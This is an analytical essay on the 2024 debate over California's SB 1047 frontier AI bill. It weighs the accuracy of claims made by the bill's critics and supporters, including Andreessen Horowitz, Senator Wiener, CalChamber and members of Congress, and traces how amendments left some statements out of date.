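Later events also suggest that a Commerce Clause challenge would have been hard to win. Bledsoe, Buffa and colleagues report that in February 2025 a federal court dismissed such claims against two California climate disclosure laws. One of them covers companies with revenue above $1 billion, but only if they do business in California, a limit SB 1047 lacked. American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, written to help small technology companies resist state laws, accepts that effects outside a state do not by themselves invalidate a law.

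The firm's two arguments also undermine each other. If developers could avoid SB 1047 by moving to Texas, the bill would have put little burden on commerce in the rest of the country, and if it burdened developers everywhere, moving would not have helped them. The arguments do not quite contradict each other, since a rule that bound only Californian developers could still have raised prices for customers elsewhere. Lawyers also often make alternative arguments without claiming that both are true, but the letter presented both as true, one directly after the other.

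Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, signed that letter and co-wrote the 2025 article, which draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of omission. In 2024, he told Wiener that the missing clause would let developers escape. The 2025 article discusses AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions that also had no language limiting it to models developed or sold in the state. Perault and Ramaswamy warn that a developer in Washington State who never did business in California "could still face liability" under that bill. Their reading is closer to Gibson Dunn's, which saw the gap in SB 1047 as a sign that the bill reached too far.

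### Speech and vagueness

Other constitutional objections were more likely to succeed. Chamber of Progress argued that computer code is protected speech and that the bill would restrain it in advance. The two Supreme Court cases it cited, *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, concerned indecent material online and violent video games, and the Court did not decide in either case how far the First Amendment protects code.

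Gibson Dunn argued more narrowly that the bill would force developers to speak by making them write assessments of their models' dangers. In August and September 2024, the federal appeals court for California ruled against assessment and reporting rules in two other state laws, one on children's online safety and one on social media. Those rules required companies to give opinions on contested subjects such as harmful content and hate speech. A court might have seen a report on whether a model can help build a weapon as closer to ordinary product safety information, but the legal risk to the bill was real. In the climate case, the court dismissed the other claims but let the free speech claims continue.

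Andreessen Horowitz added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly if they carry criminal penalties. This objection became much weaker in August, when the legislature removed the perjury clause.

### The evidence for an exodus

To support its prediction, Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters to other states or built major facilities there. The firm's footnotes show that these cases differed. Apple was building a campus in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in Cupertino. The "HP" that moved to Houston was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company, and the headline the firm cites says the move was to save costs and recruit talent. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, but in 2023 it opened a global engineering headquarters in a former Hewlett Packard Enterprise building in Palo Alto.

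Tesla's case shows that a company can move its headquarters and keep many of its engineers where they are, so the location of a headquarters is a poor measure of whether a company has left California. Moving only the headquarters would have been the least useful kind of move for avoiding SB 1047, since it would not have changed who trained the models or who used them.

The firm also cited figures showing that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that neither San Francisco nor San Jose was among the ten metropolitan areas that gained the most technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Both areas lost technology jobs in that period. These figures cover the whole technology sector during a period of mass layoffs, and the firm offered no evidence that regulation was the cause. They are also weak evidence about AI, which was growing quickly in San Francisco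 at the time.

Wiener's evidence also had gaps. He wrote that people predict an exodus whenever California regulates an industry and that "it never works out that way". He cited the state's privacy and climate laws, and San Francisco's recovery after people declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. "Never" is too strong, because some companies did leave. The industry's survival also doesn't show how many companies would have stayed or started in California without those laws. The privacy law is a particularly weak precedent if Andreessen Horowitz was right about SB 1047's reach, because the privacy law still applies to a company that leaves the state but keeps its Californian customers.

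The firm's European examples are about withholding a product from a market, which is a different decision from leaving. It wrote that Apple and Meta would not offer AI models in the European Union because of its regulations. It linked this to SB 1047 by noting that the bill's definition of AI resembled the one in the EU's AI Act. But according to the Apple article it cited, the company only "may delay" some features, and the reason given was a European competition law, not the AI Act. The Meta example is better evidence because the company did withhold a model and blamed regulatory uncertainty.

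These examples support the second half of Lofgren's warning, that developers might not release models in California, but not the claim that developers would move. A company based in San Francisco that withheld its model from Californians would have lost customers in the most populous US state and would still have had duties for the training it did there. Withholding would have been most attractive to a developer based elsewhere. It would have been least practical for a developer that published its model's weights, because anyone in California could have downloaded them.

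### California after its 2025 AI law

California eventually enacted a frontier AI law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law mainly requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

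When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It also said that the state had 15.7 per cent of US AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8 per cent in Texas, and that Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups that year. The governor's office had an interest in choosing flattering numbers, but they provide a baseline from before the law and show that California still led in AI after months of debate over SB 1047.

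OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the most to gain from escaping SB 53, still have their headquarters in the Bay Area. Investors also put $30 billion into Anthropic in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. This is evidence against the claim that any safety law for frontier AI would drive the industry out of California. The funding is weaker evidence about investment in California itself, because Anthropic can spend the money anywhere.

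SB 53 is also much less strict than SB 1047. It does not require developers to hire auditors or to be able to shut down their models, and it does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's penalties rose with the cost of training. A company that accepts SB 53 might still have left California because of SB 1047.

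Leaving California to avoid regulation would have helped an AI developer less in 2026 than in 2024, because other large markets had adopted similar rules. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names New York and Illinois as states that now have frontier AI safety laws too. The version of New York's law that its legislature passed in 2025 covered models "developed, deployed, or operating" there, even in part, so it could apply to developers based elsewhere.

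Companies and their founders also had unrelated reasons to leave California or stay. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters to Texas, and blamed a California law about schools and students' gender identity. He endorsed SB 1047 the next month. A ballot initiative proposed in late 2025 called for a one-time tax on billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect, so a founder who left that winter may have been avoiding the tax. In October 2025 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California as part of an agreement over its corporate restructuring.

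## Overstated claims by the bill's supporters

Supporters of SB 1047 also made false statements about it. The clearest was Wiener's written claim that the state could sue a developer only after a catastrophe. He also described the bill as though it required little beyond safety testing, which he said the large laboratories had already promised to do. They had promised the testing, but not most of the bill's other duties.

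### Wiener's letter of 1 July

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener accused the two firms of "highly inflammatory distortions" and asked for a debate "rooted in fact". The published version of the bill that day was the one from 20 June.

He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate its model or reduce catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs". This was false. The state could seek a fine for a violation that had harmed nobody, and an imminent threat was enough for an injunction.

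Wiener's other statements contradict this one. Six weeks earlier, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, he had written that the Attorney General could stop a company from releasing a model if its behaviour posed an imminent threat. In August, Lovely reported that Anthropic had asked Wiener to give up "pre-harm enforcement" and that he was reluctant to do so. Calvin then wrote that the August amendments meant developers could "now" face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

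The most likely explanation is that Wiener carelessly shortened his earlier account. In May he had said that the state could seek damages after a catastrophe, and had described fines and injunctions separately. In July he applied the condition for damages to every lawsuit, and used this to argue that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller" than under existing law. But the bill's duties added to those in existing law, so developers would have faced both.

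Wiener's second statement was that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". The bill's 20 June text also covered some fine-tuned models, with no minimum cost. Wiener knew this, because elsewhere in the letter he mentioned developers who "use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model". He added that qualification only once, but used the $100 million figure seven times.

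Other supporters repeated the short version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in the opening pages of its June analysis that the requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million", then set out the fine-tuning rule on the next page. Lovely used the same figure without qualification in August. The law firm Orrick (2024) described both rules in two sentences on 19 July, so an accurate summary would not have been much longer. The omission had little practical effect because the fine-tuning threshold required tens of millions of dollars of computing.

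Wiener was more seriously wrong when he treated the figure as an exemption for startups, writing that they "aren't covered by the bill". The bill had no such exemption. His statement was true of almost every startup, but only because their models were too small to be covered. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, already had billions of dollars to spend on large models.

In the third statement, Wiener wrote that "we believe the bill has never required" a developer to be able to shut down derivative models outside its control. Read literally, every version before 5 June had required this. He presented the claim as a belief and explained what he had intended, so it is better described as a mistaken reading than a false report. His added claim that recent amendments made the limit "crystal clear" is harder to defend, because the 20 June wording was still open to dispute and the legislature had to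 amend it again in August.

### The open letter of 20 May

When Wiener published *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, the bill had no dollar threshold and still contained the benchmark clause, as the deleted wording in the California Legislature's 5 June text shows.

Wiener wrote in a letter that the requirements applied only to the most expensive models, "today costing over $100 million". The actual test, which he gave in brackets, was "models trained on 10^26 flop or those with similar capabilities". The sentence is accurate if read closely, because "today" makes the figure an estimate of cost and not a legal limit. But it was misleading about the May text of the bill, because a reader could easily have taken the figure for a limit, and Wiener did not explain that the cost of matching a 2024 model would fall every year. He did acknowledge "good faith concerns" about smaller developers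 and academics, and said he was considering changes. Sixteen days later he fixed the problem by putting a $100 million threshold into the bill.

Some of his other statements in the letter were less accurate:

- He wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". It set no maximum size, but a developer without the limited duty exemption had to refrain from training or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Later in the letter, Wiener himself said that the state could prevent a release.
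- He wrote that a developer whose tests showed no signs of extremely hazardous capabilities was "in the clear". A clean test result might not have been enough for the exemption, which required the developer to exclude even the possibility of such a capability.
- He called the civil penalties "extremely modest except in the case of repeated, flagrant, malicious behavior". The maximum for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. If that cost was $100 million, the fine could reach $10 million, even for a violation that was neither flagrant nor malicious.
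- He wrote that the testing companies were already doing "would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047". He named no company and compared no test with the text, which required procedures detailed enough for outsiders to repeat.

Wiener correctly said that the bill did not require a licence, did not let members of the public sue under it, and did not punish honest mistakes as perjury. He also told readers that cloud providers would have to identify some customers, a duty he left out of his July letter.

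### What the laboratories had already promised

In July Wiener wrote that the large laboratories had "already publicly committed to perform this safety testing". He was referring to eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments applied to models more powerful than any released by mid-2023.

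The table compares them with the duties in the 20 June text, as set out by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Duty under the bill | Nearest White House commitment | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm | Internal and external testing for risks including biological weapons and cyberattacks | Close |
| Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, for unreleased weights | Close on theft only |
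| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Partial; no deadline |
| Certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury | Publish reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | Partial; nothing sworn |
| Make a model's actions traceable to it | Mark audio and images as made by AI | Partial |
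| From 2028, get an auditor's certificate before release | External testing | Slight |
| Write a protocol giving reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | None | None |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | None | None |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None | None |
| Protect whistleblowers; publish uniform prices | None | None |

Wiener's claim about testing was therefore right for the companies that had signed. He overstated it when he used it to describe the whole bill, arguing that companies would not leave California over "safety testing that they've already committed to doing". The companies had not promised to build a shutdown capability, submit to an auditor with the power to block a release, or swear to their compliance. Wiener did write that the bill would make "these and other important safety requirements" into law, but he did not say what the others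 were. The sponsors' *Setting the Record Straight* relies on the same White House commitments in its answer to members of Congress.

The commitments also included measures that were not in the bill: studying bias and discrimination, rewarding outsiders who found flaws, and using AI to address problems such as disease and climate change.

Wiener had better evidence available from 21 May 2024, the day after his open letter, when sixteen companies agreed to a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises cover much of two rows that the White House commitments left empty, the protocol and the duty to withhold a dangerous model. The main difference is that each company would set its own thresholds, whereas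 under SB 1047 a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his 11 August letter to Zoe Lofgren, Wiener wrote that the duties to test models and reduce any catastrophic risks "comport with" what the largest developers had promised in Seoul and to the White House. That version is accurate because he claimed only that these duties were consistent with the promises, and he included only duties that the promises addressed.

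Wiener also argued that companies might abandon voluntary commitments when their leaders changed or competition increased. This is a good reason to put the commitments into law, but it weakens the suggestion that the bill would cost companies little. Lovely, who supported the bill, wrote that compliance with them had been "less than perfect". A company that was not keeping its commitments would have had to spend money to start doing so.

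### Cloud providers and auditors

Supporters usually described SB 1047 as a bill about developers, but operators of large computing clusters had duties in every version. Under the enrolled text in the California Legislature's record, an operator had obligations whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. It had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details and business purpose, and the source of payment, including any bank, card or digital wallet number;
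- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and check again before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses the customer used to reach the cluster, with dates and times;
- keep records of its actions for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down the computing that the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties could have affected customers who did not train models. They depended on how much computing a customer used, whatever the purpose, and the bill did not specify the period over which to count it. A company that ran a popular chatbot on a tenth of the smallest cluster the bill covered would have performed 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed. The cluster's operator would then have had to identify the company and ask about its plans, even if another firm had trained the chatbot's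 model.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) called the rules requiring cloud companies to keep customers' payment details and internet addresses "extremely intrusive and industry-killing". "Intrusive" is a fair opinion, but "industry-killing" is not plausible, because cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and the maximum fine for a first violation was $50,000. The August amendments also let cloud companies ask business customers for corporate contact details instead of information about individual employees. The federal government had proposed similar identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024.

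Supporters disagreed about whether operators would have to give the state their customer records. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* said that operators did not have to give the Attorney General "the customer records themselves". In June, the privacy committee's staff had read almost identical wording as requiring operators to hand over customer details on request. The clause referred to "appropriate records of actions taken under this section", which could support either reading, but the sponsors presented the more reassuring one as fact.

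The enrolled text also required auditors to follow state regulations, assess the developer's internal controls, list any failures to comply and sign the report. It barred them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, and the state could seek fines from those who did. Yet the sponsors wrote in their summary that there were "no obligations for anyone who is not a developer" or a cluster operator, apart from a ban on retaliation by contractors. Earlier in the same document, they listed fines for auditors who lie or knowingly break the rules among the Attorney General's powers.

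The summary also overstates the fine for developers who violated the whistleblower protections, which made the bill look harsher than it was. It gives the fine as $50,000, but the enrolled text used the Labor Code's penalty of at most $10,000 per violation. Errors in both directions suggest haste more than an attempt to mislead.

### "Light touch" and "narrow"

Wiener called the bill "light touch" in both letters, and Calvin described it the same way in August. The phrase is a judgment, but Wiener supported it in May with checkable facts. He said he had rejected automatic liability for damage, a state licence before release, and lawsuits by members of the public. The bill contained none of these.

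SB 1047 was not light regulation compared with having no such law, which was the alternative before the legislature. The law firm Orrick wrote that the bill would impose "substantial compliance obligations" on those who trained the most powerful models. The bill was also stricter than SB 53, the law California later passed. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that its amendments to SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model, while SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

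The bill also became stricter between the two letters. On 20 June the privacy committee removed the limited duty exemption and added a requirement, starting in 2028, for an auditor's certificate before release. Wiener accepted those amendments and kept using the same phrase. The committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous", which may have been true for companies spending $100 million on computing. But the staff didn't estimate what an audit, a testing programme or a shutdown system would cost, so readers couldn't check the claim.

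Supporters' description of the bill as "narrow" was only partly accurate. The bill was narrow in the number of developers it covered, since no model then in existence met the thresholds. It was also narrow in the harms that developers had to prevent, although the last category was open-ended. But it dealt with a wide range of subjects, including cybersecurity, audits, cloud customers, employment, prices, a new state office and a public computing cluster. The enrolled text even protected whistleblowers who reported dangerous models that were not covered models, if they worked for a developer of a covered model.

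### Challenges to supporters' accuracy

Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener on 2 August that some of his legal claims were "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill. The firm was right that the $100 million threshold did not apply to fine-tuning and that nothing in the text limited the bill to companies doing business in California, and its reading of the shutdown clause was reasonable. But it did not challenge Wiener's worst error, the claim that a lawsuit required a catastrophe. Its section on civil liability discusses penalties and shutdown orders but does not mention that the state could seek a fine before any harm occurred.

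Wiener changed his description in his next letter, to Lofgren, writing that the bill covered models costing over $100 million "or derivative models that have been overhauled at significant expense". This was an improvement, but the bill's text at the time still measured fine-tuning only in computing operations, and it treated a model fine-tuned above that threshold as a new covered model rather than a derivative. The legislature added a dollar threshold for fine-tuning later that month.

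He did not change the other two points. He repeated that the duties applied to developers "doing business in California", nine days after Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that this was not in the bill. He also told Lofgren that the bill "is clear" that developers did not have to be able to shut down models they had released. He could fairly defend that reading, but the amendment that made it clear had not yet been published.

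Supporters also sometimes overstated their opponents' errors. Lovely wrote that Andreessen Horowitz's founders and partners had "brazenly lied", citing the shutdown claim as one example. His evidence was that Wiener had never intended the clause to cover open models and had amended the bill to make that clear. But a sponsor's intention does not settle what a text means, and the wording was still in dispute when the article came out on 15 August.

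In *Setting the Record Straight*, the sponsors called it "outright false" that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. They said that the bill did not require developers to follow it, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had released guidance in July. The first point was correct from 20 June, when a duty to "implement" guidance became a duty to "consider" it. The second left out a qualification. Wiener had written to Lofgren that NIST "has not yet issued final guidance" on dangerous models and had published only a detailed draft.

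### The polls

Lovely wrote that the bill's provisions had "strong support in multiple statewide polls", but did not give the questions or the results. Organisations on both sides paid for polls and got opposite answers, largely because they worded the questions differently.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll from David Binder Research. It found that 77 per cent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. This is evidence that requiring safety tests was popular, but weak evidence of support for the rest of the bill.

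The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians about SB 1047 by name on 25 and 26 August. It told respondents that the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. The poll found 70 per cent in support, 13 per cent opposed and 17 per cent unsure, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

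The description was mostly accurate but left out everything a respondent might have disliked, including the audits, the shutdown capability and the cost. It also gave no argument against the bill. Like Wiener's in July, its account of liability covered only what would happen after a catastrophe. Few people would object to holding a company responsible for a catastrophe it had carelessly allowed.

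The California Chamber of Commerce's poll found 28 per cent in support, 46 per cent opposed and 26 per cent neutral. Its question described a new state agency that would determine how companies could develop AI models, and said that small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California, and gave no argument in favour.

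This question was worse than the AI Policy Institute's because it was inaccurate as well as one-sided. The Frontier Model Division could not have approved or forbidden a model, and the legislature removed the division from the bill in August. The bill did not fine companies for disobeying officials' orders. A first violation could have led to a $20 million fine only if the model had been trained with at least $200 million of computing, which no small startup could afford.

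Support exceeded opposition by 57 points in the AI Policy Institute's poll and trailed it by 18 points in the Chamber's. Most respondents had probably heard little about the bill before the interviewer described it, so they were reacting mainly to the description. The polls show that Californians liked the idea of safety tests for advanced AI and disliked the idea of officials fining small startups. Neither side measured what voters would have thought after hearing an accurate account of the bill and the best arguments for and against it.

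## How amendments made claims out of date

Some of the false claims about SB 1047 were accurate descriptions of an earlier text that people kept repeating after the legislature changed it. *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, came out after both houses had passed the bill but still described the Frontier Model Division, which the final bill did not contain. Supporters also described amendments that the state had not yet published, so outsiders could not check their claims.

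It was easy to fall behind the bill's amendments. LegiScan lists three official texts in the four weeks from 5 June to 3 July. The July text lasted until 19 August, but the next lasted only three days.

### Approved but not yet in print

According to the bill history on FastDemocracy, a legislative tracking site, the state published the bill's new official text two days after a committee approved amendments on 18 June, one day after the 2 July vote and four days after the 15 August vote.

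On 19 June, Andreessen Horowitz posted *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). The introduction stated that developers would have to certify before training that their models would not provide "hazardous capabilities". This loosely described the limited duty exemption, which was still in the official text. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had voted the day before to remove the exemption, and the new text came out on 20 June. The firm could have found the new wording, because the committee had attached the full amended bill to its analysis.

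Other parts of the interview were already two weeks out of date. Midha warned that the compute threshold would soon cover many more models as algorithms improved, but that applied to the benchmark clause, which had been deleted on 5 June. He also asked whether the new $100 million threshold would include salaries, data and earlier training runs. The California Legislature's 5 June text already counted only the cost of the computing used to train the model.

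The August gap was longer, and the new wording was harder to work out. On Thursday 15 August the Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 to pass the bill with amendments, and the state published the first of the new wording on Monday 19 August. Until then the official text still contained the perjury clause, the Frontier Model Division and the reasonable assurance standard. Calvin summarised the changes for one of the sponsors and referred readers to the bill's text, "which will be updated in the coming days".

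A statement that officers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury would have been correct on 14 August but wrong by 22 August. On 16 August it would have matched the text in print but left out a change that the committee had already approved. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, covered both the old text and the change, reporting that the bill had "previously" exposed developers to perjury charges and that the new version required reasonable care.

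Calvin's summary was accurate on the main points, but for those four days readers had to rely on a sponsor's account. They also could not detect drafting errors from a summary, such as the misplaced $10 million wording in the definition of a derivative.

### Eight claims and the text in print

The table below shows only whether each provision was in the bill's official text on the date someone described it. A claim can misstate what a provision meant even if the provision was in the text at the time.

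| Date in 2024 | Statement | Text in print | Did the provision exist? | Verdict on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Midha's interview: developers must certify before training that a model lacks hazardous capabilities | 5 June | Yes, as an optional exemption | Current for one more day |
| By 24 June | Y Combinator: the perjury clause could send developers to jail | 20 June | Yes | Current until August |
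| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz: fine-tuning is covered "regardless of training costs" | 3 July | Yes, there was no dollar floor | Current until August |
| 6 August | Li: the kill switch will devastate open source | 3 July | Yes, in disputed wording | Current until August |
| 9 August | CalChamber: developers must make a positive safety determination before training | 3 July | No, removed on 20 June | Seven weeks out of date |
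| 15 August | Eight House Democrats: firms must "adhere" to federal guidance | 3 July | No, weakened on 20 June | Eight weeks out of date |
| 15 to 18 August | Calvin: civil penalties now require harm or imminent risk | 3 July | Not yet | Ahead of the text in print |
| 29 August or later | ASIS International: a Frontier Model Division will oversee developers | 22 August or enrolled | No | At least a week out of date |

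The new wording had been public for at least a week when each of the three outdated claims was made, and for most of the summer in the case of the Chamber and the House members, so the publication gap does not explain any of them. CalChamber most likely reused its April text.

People correcting the critics also made timing errors. Brookings judged Andreessen Horowitz's statement about fine-tuning against a minimum dollar threshold that legislators added after the firm made the statement. Midha claimed that developers had to "prove" their models safe, and Lovely replied in *Lies and deception* that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'". That was the standard when Midha spoke, but the exemption had required something stricter until 5 June.

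### The House Democrats' letter on federal guidance

The most authoritative source of an outdated claim was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August, published on the House Science Committee Democrats' site, she wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and NIST, and that this guidance "does not yet exist". Eight days later, she and seven other Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. That letter, as quoted by Lovely, contains nearly the same sentence about guidance.

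The claim matches the California Legislature's 5 June text. That version required a developer to "implement all covered guidance" before training a model without the exemption. This meant relevant guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, and industry best practices, including the precautions taken by developers of comparable models. A developer claiming the exemption had to "incorporate" the same guidance when deciding whether its model qualified.

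On 20 June the duty to implement guidance became a duty to consider it. Under the 3 July text, which was in print when Lofgren wrote, a developer "shall consider applicable guidance" from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations. The enrolled text kept the word "consider", but replaced the Division with the Government Operations Agency and added the US AI Safety Institute and industry best practices to the list.

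Lofgren's mention of industry suggests that she or her staff had worked from an old text. Industry practice was part of the definition on 5 June, but the July clause on guidance did not mention it. (The July text mentioned industry best practices elsewhere, in the duty to review the safety protocol every year.)

Her staff may instead have read the July text and thought "consider" would be binding in practice. A developer that ignored NIST might have had trouble showing that its protocol gave reasonable assurance. The July text also let the Division issue guidance containing "more specific components of or requirements under" developers' duties. But a developer that studied NIST's advice and had good reasons not to follow it would have met the duty to consider it, so "adhere" was wrong about the July text whichever explanation is right.

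In his 11 August reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener disputed only the second half of the claim, pointing to a detailed NIST draft while conceding that it was not final. He did not give the best answer, which was that his own bill no longer required developers to follow the guidance. His reply left the main error uncorrected, and the eight members repeated the sentence four days later. The sponsors corrected the error the following week in *Setting the Record Straight*.

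Government Technology, a news site for public officials, reported that the members released their letter on the Thursday the bill cleared the Appropriations Committee. They could not have been expected to describe that day's amendments, but the guidance clause had changed eight weeks earlier.

On 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, wrote to the Assembly speaker. In this letter, also from the House Science Committee Democrats, they acknowledged the amendments and praised the new public reporting rules. They attached a staff memo on the changes. They no longer claimed that firms must adhere to guidance, and instead called standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped", which is a fair objection to every version of the bill. But they referred the speaker to the earlier letter without telling him that part of it was wrong.

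Meta made the same point without the outdated verb. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes a letter in which Meta said the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". This complaint is easier to defend than Lofgren's, because a duty to consider guidance does depend on guidance existing.

### A summary of the wrong version

The ASIS article was a neutral explainer, which makes it a useful example of an error with no obvious motive. Its account of the bill matches the 3 July text rather than the one awaiting Newsom's signature:

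| Subject | ASIS article | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division with five members | Government Operations Agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The same, and more than $10 million |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| First annual audits | 2028 | 2026 |
| Incident reports go to | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
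| Who can sue | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General |

The article's list of critical harms includes cyberattacks for which a model provides "precise instructions", and conduct with limited human oversight. Both phrases entered the bill on 3 July, so the writer cannot have used the June text.

The July text made the bill look stricter in some ways and milder in others. Readers would have thought that the bill covered cheap fine-tuning if computing prices fell far enough, and that audits were more than three years away. The article quotes Morgan Lewis, whose summary covered the version the Assembly passed on 28 August, so the writer had a more recent account to compare with the July text.

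Some of the article's mistakes did not come from using an old version. It said the Division would define covered models from 2028, but the date in the July text was 2027. It said the Division would have five members, but in the July text those members belonged to the board above it. It also said developers would have to identify cloud customers, although every version placed that duty on the operators of computing clusters.

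### From Li and Lofgren to OpenAI

According to Lovely, misleading claims started with Andreessen Horowitz and were then "laundered through other, more reputable people". In this account, they passed to Fei-Fei Li and the House members, then to San Francisco congresswoman and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and finally to OpenAI. The documents support the later links better than the earlier ones.

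The link from Andreessen Horowitz to Li is the weakest. Lovely points out that the firm had invested in Li's company, which Li did not disclose in her *Fortune* article. This conflict of interest is documented, but it does not show where she got her reading of the shutdown clause. CalChamber had reported the same objection on 3 April, more than two months before the firm posted its interview with Midha. Li could also have got her reading from the bill itself, because the version in print when she wrote was ambiguous.

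No document connects Li's article to Lofgren's first letter, although Lofgren wrote the letter the day after the article appeared. The letter's four footnotes cite a paper on the effects of open models, a federal report on the same subject, a Google post about the research behind modern language models, and a news story about Meta in Europe. None of the footnotes cites Li or Andreessen Horowitz.

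The wording shows a clear link between Lofgren's letter to Wiener and the joint letter from all eight members. Besides the sentence on guidance, both warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions" or not release models in California. *Setting the Record Straight* quotes this warning from the joint letter, and it is almost word for word what Lofgren had written.

According to Lovely, Pelosi cited both Li and the representatives approvingly when she came out against the bill. *Setting the Record Straight* also says her statement repeated many of the joint letter's points. The part that ASIS International quotes calls the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", which is an opinion and does not misdescribe any clause.

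OpenAI's letter followed on 21 August. Lovely reports that it cited the opposition of Pelosi and the other representatives and quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere. Lofgren's prediction, along with the authority of the people who had endorsed it, can therefore be traced to OpenAI's letter, but on this route the outdated claim about guidance can be traced only as far as the joint letter.

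The claim also spread through Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, on a San Jose opinion site, which reprinted the passage from Lofgren's letter and told readers that companies would have to comply with guidelines nobody had yet developed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites the 7 August letter. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a technology trade association, cites the joint letter in its first footnote but correctly describes the amended bill, under which the Government Operations Agency would revise the thresholds.

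### When a disputed reading changed the bill

Some claims also led to amendments. The best-documented case is the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed partly because of the California Chamber of Commerce's mistaken "catch-22" argument. Seven weeks later, the Chamber's news service was still complaining about the pre-training determination, which had been removed with the exemption.

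The evidence on reasonable assurance is less direct. Brookings infers that critics' talk of proof and guarantees "likely played a role" in the change to reasonable care. The reasons on record are different. Calvin wrote that developers could not foresee every harm and that reasonable care was the most common standard in existing liability law. According to SC Media, Wiener said the August changes were made partly at Anthropic's request. The inference is plausible because Calvin's first reason addresses the complaint that nobody can rule out every misuse. But legislators could also have dropped the standard because of Mozilla's fair objection that its definition was too open-ended.

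Calvin gave no specific reason for removing the perjury clause, writing only that the amendments as a whole were meant to address stakeholders' concerns. Those concerns included the false claim about jail for failing to foresee misuse and the better-founded worry about careless officers. Brookings attributes some of the bill's changes to opposition caused by misconceptions, but the sponsors' explanation does not distinguish between the two complaints.

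thezvi made the strongest claim about motives, writing of the 5 June amendments that lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" had made Wiener "feel bullied". He offered no evidence of what Wiener felt. Wiener had asked for suggestions in May, and in August he told Lofgren that he had made several substantial changes "in direct response to concerns expressed by the open source community". He also had a good reason to delete the benchmark clause, whether or not anyone had misrepresented it.

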